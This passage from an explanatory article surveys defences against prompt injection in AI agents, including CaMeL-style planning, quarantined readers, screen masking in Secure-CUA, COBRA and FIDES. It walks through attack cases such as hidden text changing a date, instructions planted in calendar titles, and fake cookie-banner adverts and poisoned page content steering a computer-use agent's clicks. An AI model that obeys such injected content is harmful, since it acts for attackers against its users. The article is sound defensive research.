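The same limits apply to white text, a picture puzzle or an image patch that no person can see, so the developer doesn't need to know which trick the attacker used.

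The false date is the hardest problem to catch, because a format check accepts both 14 March and 15 March. The agent could show the user the five fields beside the original photograph before saving them. This would help if hidden text had changed the date, because the visible poster would still show the right one. If the poster itself is wrong, the user has no correct date to compare against.

The instruction in the title could do more damage later. The calendar has to store the label with the title so that an agent that reads it next week still treats the title as untrusted, but most calendars have no place for one. A simple alternative is to treat every calendar entry as untrusted, though this would make the agent stricter with entries the user typed.

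The user also loses some convenience. If the poster asks guests to reply to an address, the agent can't reply until the user types or approves that address. Many people would accept this extra step in an agent that handles their private calendar.

The overnight invoice agent can work similarly. A quarantined model reads the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. The software takes the bank account from the company's own records and pays only if the amount matches an approved order. An injected instruction could then get an invoice rejected, or perhaps get a real one paid early, but it could not send money to the attacker. A person would have to approve any new supplier or changed bank account, which is sensible because fraudsters often impersonate suppliers anyway.

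### Agents that have to look at the screen

A policy is much harder to write for a mouse click than for a "send email" tool, whose effect is clear. A click might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the pointer. Agents that click also normally look at the screen after each click to decide what to do next, so anyone whose advertisement or comment appears there can try to influence them.

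*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) keeps CaMeL's rule that the planner must finish its program before it sees anything. The program therefore includes branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. A separate vision model uses the screen to answer the program's queries and locate buttons. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

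They tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five attempts allowed at each task, the system completed 62 of the 109 automatically marked tasks that Claude had completed without the defence. This is the 57% in the paper's abstract. On the first attempt, the system completed only 31, or 28%. With UI-TARS, a small open model, the paper reports that success rose from 24.4% to 29.0% with the defence, but the higher figure allows three attempts. On one attempt, the defended agent completed about 22%.

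Extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out the one that worked. Foerster and colleagues say their figures assume this choice is always correct. On a real computer, a failed attempt may also have sent an email or deleted a file before the next one begins.

The plan also allows an attack called branch steering, in which the attacker can't add a step but can deceive the vision model about which branch to follow or where to click. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already included a step for dealing with such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. A check of the page's underlying code caught one kind of advertisement but not another. A second vision model, used as another check, couldn't reliably tell fake banners from real ones. An advertisement with small pixel changes got past both checks.

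In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a forum task. The user asked the agent to upvote a post, and malicious content on the page made the vision model return the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs, although the agent followed its plan exactly.

One remedy is to limit each branch separately. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system called COBRA that sets in advance which web requests and tool calls each branch may make. COBRA could then stop the branch that closes a cookie banner from opening an unfamiliar site, whatever the vision model outputs.

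Secure-CUA goes further and hides untrusted content from the models that choose and locate the next action. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, and the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead. Those models don't see that instruction when they choose and locate the field.

1. The software covers the review and any advertisements with labelled blanks.
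2. The main model sees the masked page and writes a short program for the next action only: get the text from the blank and type it into Description.
3. An isolated model reads the review and returns its text, which the main model never sees.
4. Another model finds the Description field on the masked page, where no advertisement can mislead it.
5. The software checks that the target is a field the agent may edit, then inserts the text.

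The instruction to use the Title field becomes harmless text in the description. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main model can respond to changes on the page because it writes a new program for every action.

Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 website tasks five times with each of three models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of them, compared with 55.12% for an ordinary agent and 13.17% for the screen-using version of CaMeL. Its loss of under two percentage points is a large improvement on earlier designs. The difference varied by model and website. With Gemini, Secure-CUA beat the ordinary agent by 20.4 points on one website, but with Opus 5 it trailed by as much as 13.4 points on another.

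The gap between Secure-CUA and CaMeL is probably somewhat inflated, because CaMeL's plans all came from the older GPT-5, while Secure-CUA used the three newer models to choose its actions. Foerster and colleagues had found that planner quality mattered more than anything else.

Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the ordinary agent, averaging seven minutes per task, and used 10% more tokens. The researchers measured these results without any attacks and relied on a mathematical proof to show that it is secure. The proof assumes that the software labels everything an attacker controls as untrusted. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand for four websites and treated each site's own buttons and text as trusted. The proof therefore does not cover a site the attacker owns, such as the imitation of DeBank that Zscaler found.

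An agent needs some way to use the information that masking hides. An earlier masking system returned only restricted types of answer, such as a number or a choice from a list. In Secure-CUA's tests, 47.6% of questions about hidden content needed free-text answers, so that restriction would have ruled out a lot of ordinary work. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) also masks the screen and adds a channel for approved data, which is meant to spare the user repeated confirmation requests.

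### Flexibility, policies and errors

How much flexibility a user loses depends on the task. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. This was true of only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but of about 43% in both banking and Slack. One banking task tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow the instructions precisely. FIDES blocks the payment because the notice is an untrusted file, and FIDES can't distinguish an honest landlord's request from a fraudulent one.

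Requests that leave the choice of action to outside content, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list", are also the most dangerous. In Ma and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more specific kinds. Much of the lost usefulness is therefore in tasks that an agent shouldn't do unsupervised. A developer can restore some of it by giving the agent a short list of permitted tasks. FIDES, for example, can let an email's content determine which of three tasks the agent does, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the message, but the content can't add a task to the list.

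Writing the policies is a more serious obstacle. Someone has to decide which data is trusted and which tools are dangerous, then keep those decisions up to date. Strict labels also accumulate. A weekly report based on 30 documents inherits the restrictions of all 30, and there may be nobody who is allowed to read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. It suggests labels that record how much of a source reached the output, and lighter restrictions on material with a verified author, such as signed documentation. *APPA* (2026) lets developers label their tools gradually. A missing label can then cause an unnecessary refusal, but it can't allow an action that full labeling would have blocked.

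Tracking data can also be slow and expensive. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes existing methods as impractical for agents that must respond quickly. Token use depends heavily on the design. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

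The least favourable evidence comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which tested a control modelled on CaMeL with agents that run shell commands. The control left the attack success rate roughly unchanged and made the agents somewhat less useful. It was a check added to an ordinary agent's commands, with a policy based on the user's request, rather than a full rebuild of CaMeL. *INFUSE* states that the result doesn't extend to every version of CaMeL, but it is still a warning to companies that might copy only the easiest part. The check is weak if the model that chooses the commands can still read the malicious file, and a single shell command can do almost anything.

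None of these designs ensures that the data they let through is true. If a wrong answer alone could cause harm, as with a medical record or an insurance claim, the developer needs a second source to check the answer against.

### Use in products

The complete designs mostly exist as research systems. The code for CaMeL and FIDES is public, and Foerster and colleagues built on both systems. It is unclear whether any widely used commercial agent ran a complete version in 2026.

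Some products have adopted parts of the approach. Claude Code's auto mode keeps untrusted files away from the classifier that approves tool calls, and Google checks the actions Gemini proposes. But in both products, the main model still reads the untrusted content and then chooses the next step, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

General-purpose assistants are the hardest products to restrict, because their makers can't know in advance what people will ask for. A company that builds an agent to file receipts can list the fields, tools and permitted recipients beforehand, and its users will hardly notice the restrictions.
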